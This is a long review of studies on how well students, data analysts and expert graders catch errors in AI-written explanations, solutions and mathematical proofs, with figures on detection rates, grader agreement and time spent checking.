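Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) varied the length of an AI model's explanations in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*. People estimated the chance that the model's answers to multiple-choice exam questions and trivia were correct. Some saw only the answer and a phrase such as "I am somewhat sure", about nine words in total. Others saw a short explanation of roughly 24 to 34 words or a long one of 64 to 115.

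Longer explanations made people more confident in the answer, but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The researchers measured this ability as the chance that a person rated a randomly chosen right answer as more likely to be correct than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.50. The average was 0.57 with no explanation and 0.54 with a long one, a difference too small to show that either was better.

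The participants had little chance of checking the explanations. When they answered the exam questions themselves with the AI's help, they chose its answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right in 33% of cases, while the AI was right in 39% of the same cases. Steyvers and colleagues' finding therefore applies mostly to people who lack the knowledge to verify an answer, and Fok and Weld's theory also predicts that explanations won't help such people.

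One physics question asks what two carts have in common immediately after a moving cart hits a stationary one and sticks to it. The answer is their velocity, because they now move together. One of the AI explanations gives this answer but wrongly claims that velocity is conserved in collisions. The moving cart slows down, and the conserved quantity is momentum. A knowledgeable reader who checked the reasoning could have noticed this error, but would have scored worse for lowering their estimate that the answer was correct.

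In the same experiments, Steyvers and colleagues looked at only the judgments where the explanation's wording matched the AI model's internal confidence, and found that people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Zhu and colleagues rewrote the least confident solutions to sound uncertain, but this improved their AI raters' balanced verifiability very little, usually by less than 0.02. Wording can convey a model's confidence, but this is of little use when the model is confident in a wrong answer.

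People may also check reasoning less carefully when they agree with its conclusion. In Park and colleagues' study of moral judgments, people who agreed with the AI model's conclusion were somewhat less likely to report an error in its reasoning (correlation −0.29). Finding an error could also have led people to disagree, so we can't tell which came first. If agreement does make people less careful, they would be especially likely to miss wrong steps that lead to a right or expected answer.

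### Which steps affect later ones

Readers who trust an answer because its steps look sound may also assume that the AI model relied on those steps. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested whether people can tell which sentences in a model's working influenced later ones. The working came from two reasoning models solving school word problems. To identify these influences, they deleted one earlier sentence, kept the others, and had the model rewrite the later sentence. If its meaning changed, the deleted sentence had influenced it.

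The researchers then gave 80 people with university degrees 50 multiple-choice questions. For each question, participants had to choose, from four marked sentences, the one whose removal would change a later sentence. They were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Even when at least half of the participants chose the same answer, that answer was right only about 40% of the time.

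In one example, a man runs three 60-metre sprints, three times a week, and the later sentence says that each sprint is 60 metres. The earlier sentence that influenced it was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." Without that sentence, the model went on to something else. Deleting the natural choice, an earlier sentence that gives the same length, made no difference, presumably because the model could still read the length in the problem.

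The natural choice is right for someone checking the derivation, because the length of a sprint supports the calculation and a remark about working step by step doesn't. Levy and colleagues' result therefore shows that people can't tell how the model produced a derivation by reading it, not that they are poor at following its logic. So they shouldn't treat convincing steps as evidence that the model reached its answer that way.

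### Easy reading as a sign of truth

One proposed reason that steps persuade people is processing fluency, or how easily a person takes in information. Psychologists use the term to explain why people may believe a statement because it is easy to read. Readers who feel that each line of a derivation follows smoothly might not ask why it follows. Kim and colleagues suggest that people who lack the time or knowledge to check an explanation will rely on cues such as fluency, which are plentiful in AI models' writing.

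None of the experiments with people in this section tests that idea directly. Longer explanations take more effort to read, so fluency probably doesn't explain the effect that Steyvers and colleagues found. They suggest that people processed the text shallowly and took its length as a sign of quality. Confident wording, which made people less likely to report errors in Park and colleagues' study, changes the tone of a text more than how easy it is to read. In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025), people rated summaries of an AI model's working as easier to understand than the original, but nobody measured whether they missed more errors.

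The closest test used AI raters. Zhu and colleagues had an AI model rewrite solutions from three small models in numbered steps, in formal prose, or in shorter and simpler language, without changing the answer. On GSM8K, each style made each model's wrong answers harder to catch. Among wrong answers that had looked right without any steps, the share that raters caught fell by 6 to 19 percentage points. On the harder problems in MATH500, the same rewriting made wrong answers easier to catch in some cases and harder in others.

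Rewriting solutions to add information about possible errors gave better results than changing only their style. An AI model compared each solution with other solutions to the same problem, and where they disagreed, its rewrite pointed out the possible error. This raised balanced verifiability by 0.02 to 0.08 for all three models on both sets of problems.

But easier reading doesn't always make people less critical. Zhou and colleagues' displays made the steps easier to follow, and students caught more of the planted errors. A clear layout can leave readers more time and attention for checking, or it can make checking seem unnecessary. Which effect is stronger may depend on whether the reader has to check. Zhou and colleagues' students had to name the wrong step whenever they rejected a solution, while participants in the factual experiments could agree with an answer without examining its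 explanation.

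## Students and data analysts faced with wrong AI solutions

People usually come across a wrong AI solution while doing something else, such as finishing a problem sheet, learning a method or writing a report. Participants in the planted-error experiments knew their job was to judge the AI model's work, but students and analysts have to decide for themselves whether to check it.

### Physics students and early versions of ChatGPT

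The earliest studies date from 2023 and tested a chatbot that was far worse at physics than current ones. In *Unreflected Acceptance*, Krupp, Steinert and colleagues (2023) gave 27 university students with a background in physics half an hour to answer four questions adapted from the International Physics Olympiad, a contest for school students. The students could use ChatGPT however they liked and rate each reply good, neutral or bad. The researchers had picked questions that ChatGPT couldn't answer directly, and physicists judged about 22% of its replies correct.

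Students rated 91% of the correct replies and 57% of the wrong ones as good. These percentages match the study's other totals only if they exclude neutral ratings, which made up 29% of all ratings. If a neutral rating counts as not accepting a reply, students accepted roughly 38% of the wrong ones. Students left about 40% of the replies unrated.

Most students relied on the replies anyway. They took 62% of their final answers from ChatGPT and scored an average of 1.04 points out of 12. One said, "I copied everything, I typed it in and that was it." A group of 12 who used a search engine instead averaged 1.83 points. Most of that group took part online, while the ChatGPT group came in person, so the tool may not explain the whole difference. Students who did better on a physics pretest also scored higher with ChatGPT. They may have been better at spotting its errors or better at solving the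 questions themselves.

Dahlkemper, Lahme and Klein (2023), in *How do physics students evaluate artificial intelligence responses on comprehension questions?*, looked more closely at the role of knowledge. They asked about 100 students to rate four answers to each of three questions. The researchers had written one of the four answers to each question, the only one that was correct and complete, but told the students that ChatGPT had written them all.

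The hardest question was why scraps of paper at the bottom of a glass of water rise and gather in the middle after someone stirs the water. Friction slows the water near the bottom, creating a second, weaker flow that carries the scraps inwards along the bottom and up through the centre. One of ChatGPT's answers wrongly attributed the effect to buoyancy and a "natural balancing of the currents". Students rated this answer nearly as accurate as the correct one, although the small gap was statistically significant. On the easiest question, which most had already seen in an exercise class, they gave the correct answer 4.0 out of 5 for accuracy and the three faulty ones an average of about 2.1.

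Students who expected to do well on a question distinguished the correct answer from the faulty ones more sharply, but only on the two easier questions. They also tended to rate well-written answers as more accurate. Good writing may have persuaded them, or believing an answer may have made it seem better written. These students saw a correct answer among the faulty ones, an advantage that someone using a chatbot at home usually lacks.

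### Wrong advice during a quiz

*Do Students Rely on AI?* (Zheng, Hao and colleagues, 2025) is a field study of 315 conversations in which 182 university students in real courses asked ChatGPT (GPT-4) about quiz problems, mostly in mathematics and the sciences. The researchers used another AI model to label whether the advice was right, whether it addressed the question, and whether the student followed it.

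| ChatGPT's advice | Conversations | Student followed it | Right final answer if followed | Right final answer if not followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right and relevant | 212 | 131 (62%) | 65 of 131 (50%) | 35 of 81 (43%) |
| Right but irrelevant | 47 | 2 (4%) | 1 of 2 | 6 of 45 (13%) |
| Wrong | 56 | 30 (54%) | 17 of 30 (57%) | 9 of 26 (35%) |

Zheng, Hao and colleagues concluded that students did not rely too heavily on the AI. Overall reliance was low, but there is little evidence in the table that students could tell good advice from bad. Students followed wrong advice 54% of the time and right, relevant advice 62% of the time, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

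The labels may be unreliable, because the last two columns show that students who followed wrong advice got the right answer at least as often as those who followed right advice. Some of the "wrong" advice may have contained only a minor slip, or the labelling model may have been mistaken, since it matched human labels in only a little over 85% of the cases the researchers compared.

In a smaller study, *Help or Hype?*, Mirza and Rebello (2025) let 49 community-college students use ChatGPT for one problem in a graded quiz. In the problem, someone on a platform throws a firecracker, the wind gives it a constant horizontal acceleration of magnitude 7 m/s², and it lands directly below the thrower. The wind must therefore blow against the throw. ChatGPT often got the direction of the acceleration wrong, or calculated the time of flight from the vertical motion when the height was still unknown.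 Such errors were more common when students gave it only part of the problem.

One student solved a problem correctly without help, then scored eight points lower on a nearly identical one after asking ChatGPT for the first step and leaving out the word "magnitude" when describing the wind's acceleration. Most students used ChatGPT for guidance. Among the smaller number who used it mainly to verify their own work, a few caught and corrected its mistakes. Having an answer of their own probably helped them, but students who choose to verify may also be stronger to begin with.

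AI models now make far fewer errors on ordinary coursework. Donaldson, Nawaz and colleagues (2026), in *Using Large Language Models in Physics Education*, report near-perfect scores for recent models on university problems in mechanics, electromagnetism and quantum mechanics. The errors that remain can be hard to predict. *Performance and failure modes of AI chatbots on a novel concept inventory* (2026) describes a chatbot that was consistently wrong about how to combine velocities, as for a passenger walking along a moving train. Chatbots also misread drawings and then reasoned plausibly from the misreading, so a student could not find the error by checking only the text. Because there are fewer wrong solutions, students will accept fewer of them than in 2023. They may also catch a smaller share of the wrong solutions they see, which research on rare targets gives some reason to expect.

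### Chatbots that make mistakes on purpose

Researchers can measure this share more reliably if they control the errors. For *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?*, Li, Song and colleagues (2025) built a chatbot that taught introductory statistics and programmed it to make specific factual errors. The 177 participants worked through practice problems and could consult the chatbot, an online textbook and a search engine. Every reply had a button for reporting a problem, and the researchers paid a small bonus for reports.

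Learners still had only about a 15% chance of reporting an error, according to *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (2025), a Stevens News announcement from Li's university. Learners whose chatbot made errors got 25% to 30% of the practice problems right, compared with 60% to 66% for those whose chatbot made none.

Some learners may have noticed an error without reporting it. In *Is That Clear?*, a 2026 experiment, people could request changes to AI responses, some of which contained planted errors. They named the error in 38% of the flawed responses but said they had noticed it in 50%. When the AI had asked clarifying questions beforehand, the figures were 30% and 40%. If learners in the statistics study failed to report a similar share of the errors they noticed, they noticed about 20% of all the errors. The sharp fall in their practice scores also suggests that most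 of the unreported errors went unnoticed.

Another experiment seems to contradict the finding that errors harm learning. In *When LLMs Hallucinate*, Steinbach, Bhandari and colleagues gave 252 learners 12 mathematics problems and randomly assigned them to receive AI feedback that was always right, wrong half the time or always wrong, or no feedback. Learners whose feedback was always right and those whose feedback was always wrong both improved significantly more than those without feedback. Those whose feedback was always wrong also spent longer on the task, reported more confusion and rated the feedback as less accurate. Steinbach and colleagues suggest that noticing the errors made these learners think harder.

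People soon notice when feedback is wrong every time, but are less likely to catch the errors of a chatbot that is usually right. The group whose feedback was wrong half the time showed no significant improvement. The studies also used different measures. Li, Song and colleagues looked at practice problems that learners solved while the chatbot was misleading them, whereas Steinbach and colleagues compared answers to identical questions before and after the feedback. The result from Steinbach and colleagues therefore doesn't show that occasional errors are harmless.

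The Hechinger Report describes a school experiment in Turkey in which nearly a thousand students practised mathematics in the autumn of 2023, some of them with ChatGPT. ChatGPT gave the right answer only half the time, and its method was wrong in 42% of cases. The students who used it did worse on a later test. This result is sometimes read as evidence that wrong solutions do harm, but the lower scores can't be attributed to the errors alone, because students who copy correct solutions also miss out on practice.

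### Errors that learners are least able to catch

Many of the learners in the statistics study checked a reply only if it conflicted with what they already believed. This is a sensible shortcut for an expert, but it fails for someone who knows little or whose own misconception matches the chatbot's error. Others assumed that the chatbot knew better. Participants who trusted it less reported errors more often, and those who knew less about statistics had a larger drop in their practice scores. In Steinbach and colleagues' experiment, learners with more prior knowledge were also better at recognizing wrong feedback.

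Whether students notice an error depends on the kind of error as well as on the student. *Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?* (2025) examined AI feedback on statistics exams. Feedback on a question about people who owned dogs or cats mentioned birds and fishes, which any attentive student can see is wrong. Other feedback treated Pearson's and Spearman's correlations as interchangeable and didn't mention that Spearman's also works for ranked categories such as "low, medium, high". Students would need to know the material already to notice that omission. The paper assumes that errors like this do more lasting damage, but it did not measure their effect on students.

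In *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective* (2026), students mostly recalled errors that were easy to verify, such as references that don't exist, and seldom mentioned flawed reasoning. Since students could describe only the errors they noticed, their accounts don't show how many they missed.

At research level, lack of knowledge can also make checking very slow. *All Quiet on the AI Front* (2026), an account of an undergraduate research programme in mathematics, says that an expert may quickly find the gap in an AI-written proof, while a novice could spend a week on technical details before finding it. This is a mentor's impression, but it fits the finding that mathematicians look for the unstated reason why one line follows from another.

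### Data analysts

There is much less research on people who check AI-written data analyses at work. Such an analysis is a derivation whose steps are operations on a table, such as selecting rows, grouping them, or calculating a total or an average. A person can check the final figures, the code that produced them, or the data at each stage.

In *How Do Analysts Understand and Verify AI-Assisted Data Analyses?* (2023), analysts who reviewed AI-written work often relied on quick sanity checks of the data. They also needed to understand operations such as sums, averages and counts to verify how the AI had grouped the data and calculated results for each group. Experience in data analysis was often essential.

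A wrong answer can pass a sanity check. Suppose a company has 900 orders averaging £20 at one branch and 100 orders averaging £60 at another. Asked for the average order value, an AI model averages the two branch figures and answers £40. The correct answer is £24, because most orders came from the first branch. The code runs without an error message, both branch averages are correct, and £40 looks reasonable because it falls between them. An analyst will catch the mistake only by checking how the model combined the groups or by recalculating the average from the original orders.

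There seem to be no good figures for how often analysts miss such errors in data analyses or financial calculations. Students who worked alone to inspect Panko's spreadsheet missed 37% of the errors, even though they were looking for them.

### Does it help to expect errors?

Students who look for errors usually find far more than 15% of them. In *VArsity*, a 2025 study of a power-engineering course, an assignment asked students to identify and correct ChatGPT's mistakes. In spring 2025 the solution came from the reasoning model o1 and contained three errors. Of the 30 students, 11 found all three and 7 found none. On average, students found 56% of the errors.

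The main error was in the method. The task was to choose two settings for a circuit so that any load between −36 and 60 units would be close to one of them. ChatGPT put the settings at the two ends of the range, which leaves a load in the middle 48 units away from both. Settings at −12 and 36 would put every load within 24 units of one of them. Most of the arithmetic was correct, so recalculating each line would not have revealed the error. One student solved the problem before reading ChatGPT's solution, got the same wrong answer, and didn't know how to continue. GPT-4's errors in 2023 were cruder, and 21 of 28 students found all or nearly all of them.

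The 15% in the statistics study differs greatly from these results and from those of Zhou and colleagues' experiment, where readers of plain text caught at least 71% of planted errors. But the studies also differ in subject, in how hard the errors were to find, and in how much the participants knew. The statistics learners had some warning, because the researchers had asked them to report problems, but checking wasn't their main task.

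Isolating the effect of expecting errors would require changing only what people are told. Nagashima, Hladký and Rief (2026) came close in *Warning About AI Fallibility Increases Help-Seeking in an Intelligent Tutoring System*. In their study, 252 seventh-graders in Tokyo practised equations with a cartoon fox that gave hints. Some were told that the fox could make mistakes and that they should think critically about its guidance, while the others were asked to read its guidance carefully. The warned students requested more hints (1.09 per step, compared with 0.75), but the groups did not differ significantly in the students' own error rate or the time they took.

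The fox never made a mistake, so the experiment couldn't measure how well students detect errors. It isn't clear that the warning made students more critical, since they responded by asking the fox for more help. Repeating the experiment with a tutor that sometimes makes mistakes would show whether warned students catch more errors and whether they also reject more correct hints.

Other studies change people's expectation of errors along with something else, or don't vary it at all. Weijers, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *From Intuition to Understanding*, told physics students that an AI "peer" could get up to 40% of questions wrong. Students who discussed their mistakes with it later scored 10.5 percentage points higher on a test than those who discussed the history of physics. This shows that people can learn from an AI model they know to be unreliable, but both groups received the warning,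 so the study didn't measure the warning's effect.

Li, Song and colleagues (2026) followed up the statistics study by testing a chatbot that expressed uncertainty in every reply (*Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots*). Learners adopted fewer of its wrong answers, but the effects on their learning were mixed. Expressing uncertainty in every reply doesn't show which replies are wrong, so it may just have made people use the chatbot less.

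Rewards can also make people more careful. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), people with access to AI advice that was usually wrong almost stopped admitting that they didn't know an answer, and they became more confident and less accurate. When the researchers paid for accuracy, people consulted the AI less, overrode it more often and answered more accurately, although they still admitted ignorance less often than people without the AI.

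People who know a subject may still fail to examine a solution critically. In *Probing AI-generated physics solutions and preparing students to critique them* (Borse, Bralin and colleagues, 2026), 24 groups of three students evaluated an AI solution about a ball rolling inside a spinning bowl. The solution skipped the required numerical calculation and gave only a rough description of the motion. Fifteen groups had first solved a simpler rolling problem themselves, most of them correctly. Many of these groups still accepted the AI solution, largely because it looked polished, and several others rejected it because of their own misconceptions. The other nine groups, which had instead practised criticizing an AI solution with guiding questions, more often raised the same objections as experts. The researchers did not count how many groups found each fault, so the size of the difference is unknown.

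## Labelling and grading of AI solutions by trained experts

AI companies and university researchers recruit experts to label the steps of AI solutions or grade whole proofs, then use the verdicts to train AI models or test AI checkers. Unlike students and data analysts, these experts read the solutions only to find what is wrong with them. They expect errors, many have passed a test of their skill, and most have a trusted answer or solution to consult.

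The experts' verdicts serve as the answer key in this work, so there is no separate key for checking the experts. Researchers can calculate a detection rate when errors are planted, but here they can mostly measure only how often experts agree. If two experts disagree about a clear error, one of them is wrong, but both may be wrong even when they agree.

### Labels for single steps

Researchers at the AI company OpenAI collected an early and very large set of step labels, described in *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023). The set has 1,085,590 labels on 101,599 AI solutions to competition problems, and the researchers used it to train an AI model to judge steps. They named it PRM800K after the roughly 800,000 labels left once they removed test questions and steps that labellers couldn't judge.

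Labellers marked each step positive, neutral or negative. In one problem, a fraction equals 2/5, its denominator is 7 less than 3 times its numerator, and the task is to find the numerator x. The solution starts with x/(3x − 7) = 2/5, so 5x = 2(3x − 7) and 5x = 6x − 14, which gives x = 14. Each of these steps is correct and makes progress, so each deserves a positive label. A step that only swapped the two sides of an equation would be neutral, because it is correct but makes no progress. A step that wrongly expanded 2(3x − 7) as 6x − 7 would be negative.

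A step can be labelled negative without being false. To be labelled neutral or positive, a step had to be correct, reasonable and appropriate in context, with calculations that were easy to verify. Every other step was negative under the instructions, so a labeller could reject a true statement that packed too much calculation into one line. This rule makes sense for teaching an AI model to write checkable solutions, but anyone who treats the labels as a record of false steps will overcount errors.

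In the main phase of the project, which supplied about 95% of the labels, labellers stopped at the first step they marked as negative. In an earlier phase, labellers had compared several possible next steps, sometimes written their own, and spent a lot of time on long, uninteresting solutions. Stopping early saved time, but nobody looked at the rest of a solution after a step was marked negative, even if that label was wrong.

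Before the main phase, every labeller worked through 30 test questions for which the researchers had already decided which steps it was reasonable to call incorrect. Labellers had to agree with the researchers at least 75% of the time, so someone who disagreed on nearly one question in four could still join the project, though most may have scored well above the pass mark. The researchers then mixed 10 to 20 more test problems into each of ten rounds of work, removed labellers whose quality slipped too far, and prepared teaching material on common mistakes.

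Lightman and colleagues also showed the labellers the correct final answer, which an ordinary reader would not have. They mostly chose solutions with wrong final answers, so only 13% of the solutions in the main phase reached the correct answer. A labeller could therefore tell from the final answer that a solution contained an error before looking for it, so PRM800K mostly records how people locate errors they already know exist. Those errors were probably harder to find than average, because the researchers picked wrong solutions that their best AI checker had rated highly.

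### Agreeing on where the error is

Zheng and colleagues recorded how easily experts agreed when labelling solutions for ProcessBench, the collection of 3,400 AI solutions with marked first errors. Each expert had passed an examination and a tutorial. Three experts read each solution and either named the first wrong step or said there was none. If they disagreed, a fourth expert read the solution, and then a fifth if necessary. The researchers kept a solution as soon as three verdicts matched and discarded it if no three matched after five readings.

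The table covers the solutions that were kept. The last column shows how many of those with a right final answer contained a wrong step.

| Problems | First three agreed, flawed solutions | First three agreed, sound solutions | Five readings needed, flawed solutions | Five readings needed, sound solutions | Right answers with a wrong step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school arithmetic) | 66.7% | 95.9% | 12.1% | 0.5% | 3.5% |
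| MATH (competitions) | 59.4% | 91.9% | 16.2% | 3.4% | 18.8% |
| OlympiadBench | 52.8% | 85.0% | 23.1% | 5.9% | 32.2% |
| Omni-MATH (Olympiad level) | 47.8% | 80.1% | 26.6% | 6.2% | 51.8% |

Experts agreed much less often about flawed solutions than about sound ones, even for school arithmetic. This is partly because they had to agree on where the error was. A flawed solution with eight steps has eight possible locations, and two experts who notice the same mistake but mark neighbouring lines count as disagreeing. For a sound solution, experts only have to agree that there is no error, and they would do so even if they all skimmed the solutions and accepted every one.

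These percentages don't distinguish experts who missed an error from experts who marked it one line away. This can make a large difference. In Yeadon and colleagues' pilot, annotators agreed on whether a solution contained an error twice as often as they agreed on which step it was in.

The agreement rates are inflated because they leave out discarded solutions. Zheng and colleagues discarded about 30% of solutions, nearly all because the experts could not agree. The first three experts agreed on about 2,240 of the 3,400 solutions in the final collection, or 66%. If those 3,400 were 70% of the total, experts read about 4,860 solutions, and the first three agreed on 46% of them. If the discards were spread evenly over the collection, the rate for flawed Omni-MATH solutions would fall from 48% to about 33%. The real figure is probably lower, because harder problems tended to need more annotators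 and so were more likely to end without agreement.

Because of the discards, the collection contains the errors that experts could agree on, so a person or an AI model tested as a checker will probably score better on it than on unselected solutions.

The last column of the table shows how often a reader who relied on a right final answer would miss a wrong step. This was rare for school arithmetic, but slightly more than half of the Omni-MATH solutions with right answers contained a wrong step. These shares don't carry over directly to current models, because the solutions came from Qwen and Llama models available in 2024 and the experts counted a missing justification as an error if it affected the solution's validity. Zheng and colleagues found that the shares were higher on harder problems for every model, and that no model stood out.

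Later models differed more in how often their correct answers came with valid proofs. *The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025) compared scores for final answers alone with scores that also required a valid proof. Three models had similar scores for answers alone, but requiring a valid proof lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's score by 8% and o3's by almost 30%. A correct answer from o3 was therefore much weaker evidence of a valid proof than one from Gemini 2.5 Pro.

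### Sixteen minutes per step

Hard2Verify has the most detailed figures on how much work checking takes. Pandit and colleagues had experts label every step of 200 AI solutions to problems from recent mathematical Olympiads and similar contests. The solutions came from GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. Of the 52 annotators, 35 had at least a graduate degree in mathematics or a related field. The annotators worked with the official solutions and could use computer algebra, web searches and AI models.

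Grading a solution took 90 minutes on average, and three rounds of review took another 63 minutes in total. The longest solutions took up to four hours. Grading and review together come to more than 500 hours for 1,860 steps, or about 16 minutes per step, of which the first grading took about 10. At this pace, one person would need 32 hours to grade a 200-step derivation once, and the reviews would bring the total to 55 hours. In contrast, the students in Zhou and colleagues' experiment spent about a minute on an entire solution of four to seven steps.

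The comparison isn't exact, because a step in an Olympiad proof can be a paragraph with several claims. The annotators also had strict instructions to confirm, whenever a step used a theorem, that all its conditions held and that the solution stated and applied its conclusion correctly. When a solution said that a second case followed by a similar argument, they had to verify that it did. A careful reader may have to reconstruct half a page of working to check a claim like this, which an AI model can write in a few words.

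The annotators found errors in some steps that an AI checker accepted. In one solution, Gemini 2.5 Pro treated two polynomials as identical after showing only that they were equal at a single point. Different polynomials can be equal at a point, as x² and 2x − 1 are at x = 1. In another solution, Claude Sonnet 4 divided a problem into cases and left one out. Omissions are also hard to label because, according to the annotators' instructions, a proof that misses a case has no particular step to mark as wrong.

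The annotators labelled 780 of the 1,860 steps incorrect. Most of these labels fell in the middle of the solutions, after a few correct opening steps. Under Pandit and colleagues' rule, every step that depends on an error is also incorrect, so one early mistake can produce a long run of incorrect labels. The models therefore didn't necessarily make most of their new mistakes in the middle. The rule also explains why step scores and solution scores differ so much. More than half of Claude Sonnet 4's steps were correct, but only 4 of its 72 solutions were correct throughout.

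Grading whole proofs takes less time. *QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026) reports that 48 experts spent more than 1,000 hours on more than 1,300 university-level proofs, or roughly 45 minutes per proof, including second and third opinions.

Dekoninck and colleagues' judges must have worked even faster. Thirteen of them graded 5,062 proofs in four weeks, about a tenth of them twice. Even if every judge had worked every day, each would have had to grade about 15 proofs a day, which would have taken 23 hours at the 90 minutes per proof that Pandit and colleagues' annotators needed. Dekoninck and colleagues designed their procedure for speed because judges could not reasonably spend hours on each problem.

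The projects don't show whether faster grading misses more errors, because they used different problems and standards. Only a comparison of the same proofs graded at both speeds could show that.

### Agreement on research-level proofs

Experts agree more about whether a solution reached the right result than about what is wrong with its reasoning. For *IMProofBench*, Schmitt, Bérczi and colleagues (2025) collected research-level problems from mathematicians, who then graded AI models' solutions to their own problems without knowing which model had written each one. They gave each solution 0 to 3 points for overall progress and answered eight yes-or-no questions about its strengths and errors. To test reliability, several people graded solutions to 43 of the problems, which produced 144 comparisons between pairs of graders.

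| What the graders judged | How often two graders agreed |
|---|---|
| Correct end result | 93.7% |
| Understanding of the problem | 81.5% |
| Useful progress | 75.9% |
| Invented facts | 74.4% |
| Misunderstood concept | 74.0% |
| Mistake in a calculation | 70.4% |
| Creative or new idea | 68.9% |
| Faulty logic | 66.7% |

The graders' high agreement on the end result is weak evidence that people check derivations well, since a grader can often compare the result with the author's solution without following the argument. The question about logic is closer to checking the steps, and the graders disagreed on it a third of the time.

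Graders would also agree on some errors by chance. If each grader reported faulty logic in 40% of solutions at random, two graders would agree 52% of the time. Chance agreement is higher for rare errors. If each reported invented facts in 15% of solutions at random, they would agree about 75% of the time, close to the 74% that Schmitt and colleagues observed. This doesn't prove that the graders were guessing, because the rates of reported errors in the double-graded sample may have been different. But it makes 74% agreement on an uncommon fault much weaker evidence of reliable grading than it seems.

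Two graders gave the same overall score 56.2% of the time and came within one point of each other 89.6% of the time, which Schmitt and colleagues describe as high agreement. But on their scale, 3 points means a complete solution and 2 means major progress, so graders can disagree about whether a proof is complete and still count as agreeing within one point. Anyone who wants to rely on the proof needs to know whether it is complete. Two people who picked scores at random would come within one point 62.5% of the time.

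Some of the disagreements arose because the second grader wrongly rejected a solution, not knowing that a theorem it cited existed. Schmitt and colleagues expect this to happen less with the main graders, who know the subject of their own problems better. Graders are also likely to make the opposite mistake of accepting a false result, because AI models often include a single false claim in an otherwise reasonable proof and present it confidently, for example as a "well-known result". A reader who doesn't know the field has to look up an obscure theorem to tell whether it is real or invented, and otherwise risks raising a false alarm or missing an error.

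### Long answers and partial credit

In *GTBench*, Nader, Aljabea and colleagues (2026) had three experienced university teachers grade AI answers to 11 graduate-level problems in graph theory, the mathematics of networks. Five models answered each problem twice, once with only the question and once with an added instruction to reason step by step. The graders had reference solutions and scored each answer as wrong, partly correct or fully correct. They then converted their own scores to correct or incorrect.

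Agreement between pairs of graders ranged from 0.48 to 0.83 on Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement expected by chance. At a kappa of 0.48, the two graders gave the same verdict on about four answers out of five. The kappa is low despite this because the graders rejected most of the answers, so they would often have agreed by chance. One pair's kappa fell from 0.77 for ordinary answers to 0.48 for step-by-step answers, while another's rose from 0.69 to 0.83. With only 55 answers of each type, changes of this size could be due to chance.

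The graders reported that they found it hard to identify the core argument in Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's very long answers. The model wrote about 4,000 words per answer, and about 7,600 when told to reason step by step, compared with 243 and 310 for GPT-5. This is one of the few pieces of evidence that length makes AI proofs harder for experts to check. However, the longest answers came from a much weaker model, so the graders may have struggled partly because there was no clear argument to find.

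In *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2025), five experts scored 435 AI proofs on the finer scale that competition graders use, from 0 to 7. More than one expert graded 41% of the proofs, and their scores were within one point of each other 87.5% of the time. Here too, two graders would count as agreeing if one found a proof perfect and gave it a 7 while the other found a small flaw and gave it a 6.

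In a study by Gonzalez and colleagues, experts passed 67.7% of the proofs, giving each at least 0.9 out of 1. Many of the failed proofs in mathematical analysis scored 0.75. These had a sound structure but a subtle, fatal gap, such as confusing two ways in which a sequence of functions can converge. A reader who checked only whether the overall plan made sense would probably accept most of them.

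### Estimating how often experts miss errors

Dekoninck and colleagues' project comes closest to measuring how often experts miss an AI model's own errors in proofs. The judges had competed at the International Mathematical Olympiad or reached the last stages of selection for it. They marked each proof correct or incorrect and gave a written reason, but could abstain if a proof was outside their expertise or too convoluted. They marked less than 3% of proofs as uncertain.

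In a pilot, four judges graded about 300 proofs, and the researchers used their disagreements to decide which omissions to allow in a correct proof. These rules removed much of the ambiguity that makes mathematicians disagree about human-written proofs. In the full project, two judges agreed on 90.4% of the proofs they both graded. A coordinator reviewed the disagreements and found that most arose because a judge had overlooked an error, so clearer rules could not have prevented them.

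Dekoninck and colleagues estimated each judge's error rate from the rate of agreement. If each judge is wrong with probability p, independently of the other, two judges agree when both are right or both are wrong:

(1 − p)² + p² = 0.904

This gives p = 5%. But the formula treats missed errors and false alarms alike, whereas most disagreements came from missed errors. Suppose that all of them did. If a share F of proofs is flawed and each judge misses a share m of the flawed ones, the two judges disagree on 2Fm(1 − m) of all proofs, and a single judge rejects F(1 − m) of them. The judges disagreed on 9.6% of proofs and rejected 57%, so

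m = 0.096 / (2 × 0.57) = 8.4%

On these assumptions, a single judge catches about 92% of flawed proofs, but about 12% of the proofs the judge approves would still be flawed. If the 5% error rate applied equally to sound and flawed proofs, the figure would be about 7%. So even when the overall error rate is low, there can be considerable doubt about a proof that one expert has approved.

### Errors that every grader misses

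Both calculations assume that the judges make their mistakes independently. Errors that all of them overlook don't lower agreement, so even perfect agreement couldn't rule them out. If 5% of all proofs contained an error that none of these judges would notice, each judge would have to misjudge 10% of proofs, twice the published estimate, to produce the same 90.4% agreement.

Experts sometimes all miss the same error. In less than 1% of cases, Zheng and colleagues' experts agreed that every step was correct even though the final answer did not match the reference answer, which they could see. Some of the reference answers may have been wrong, but most of these cases came from the Olympiad-level problems, where experts are most likely to miss something. The researchers could find and remove these cases only because the final answers did not match. If the experts overlooked a wrong step in a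 solution that reached the right answer, the solution was included in the collection and labelled as correct.

Graders with similar training often have the same gaps in their knowledge and may rely on the same AI tools. Pandit and colleagues' annotators could consult AI models. After the first few hundred proofs, Dekoninck and colleagues' judges saw AI-written summaries of possible problems. If the AI model doesn't flag an error, two graders who rely on it may both pay less attention to that step.

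Comparing several AI solutions doesn't reliably help either. Schmitt and colleagues found that different models sometimes take the same invalid shortcut, which can mislead a user into thinking the models have confirmed each other's arguments.

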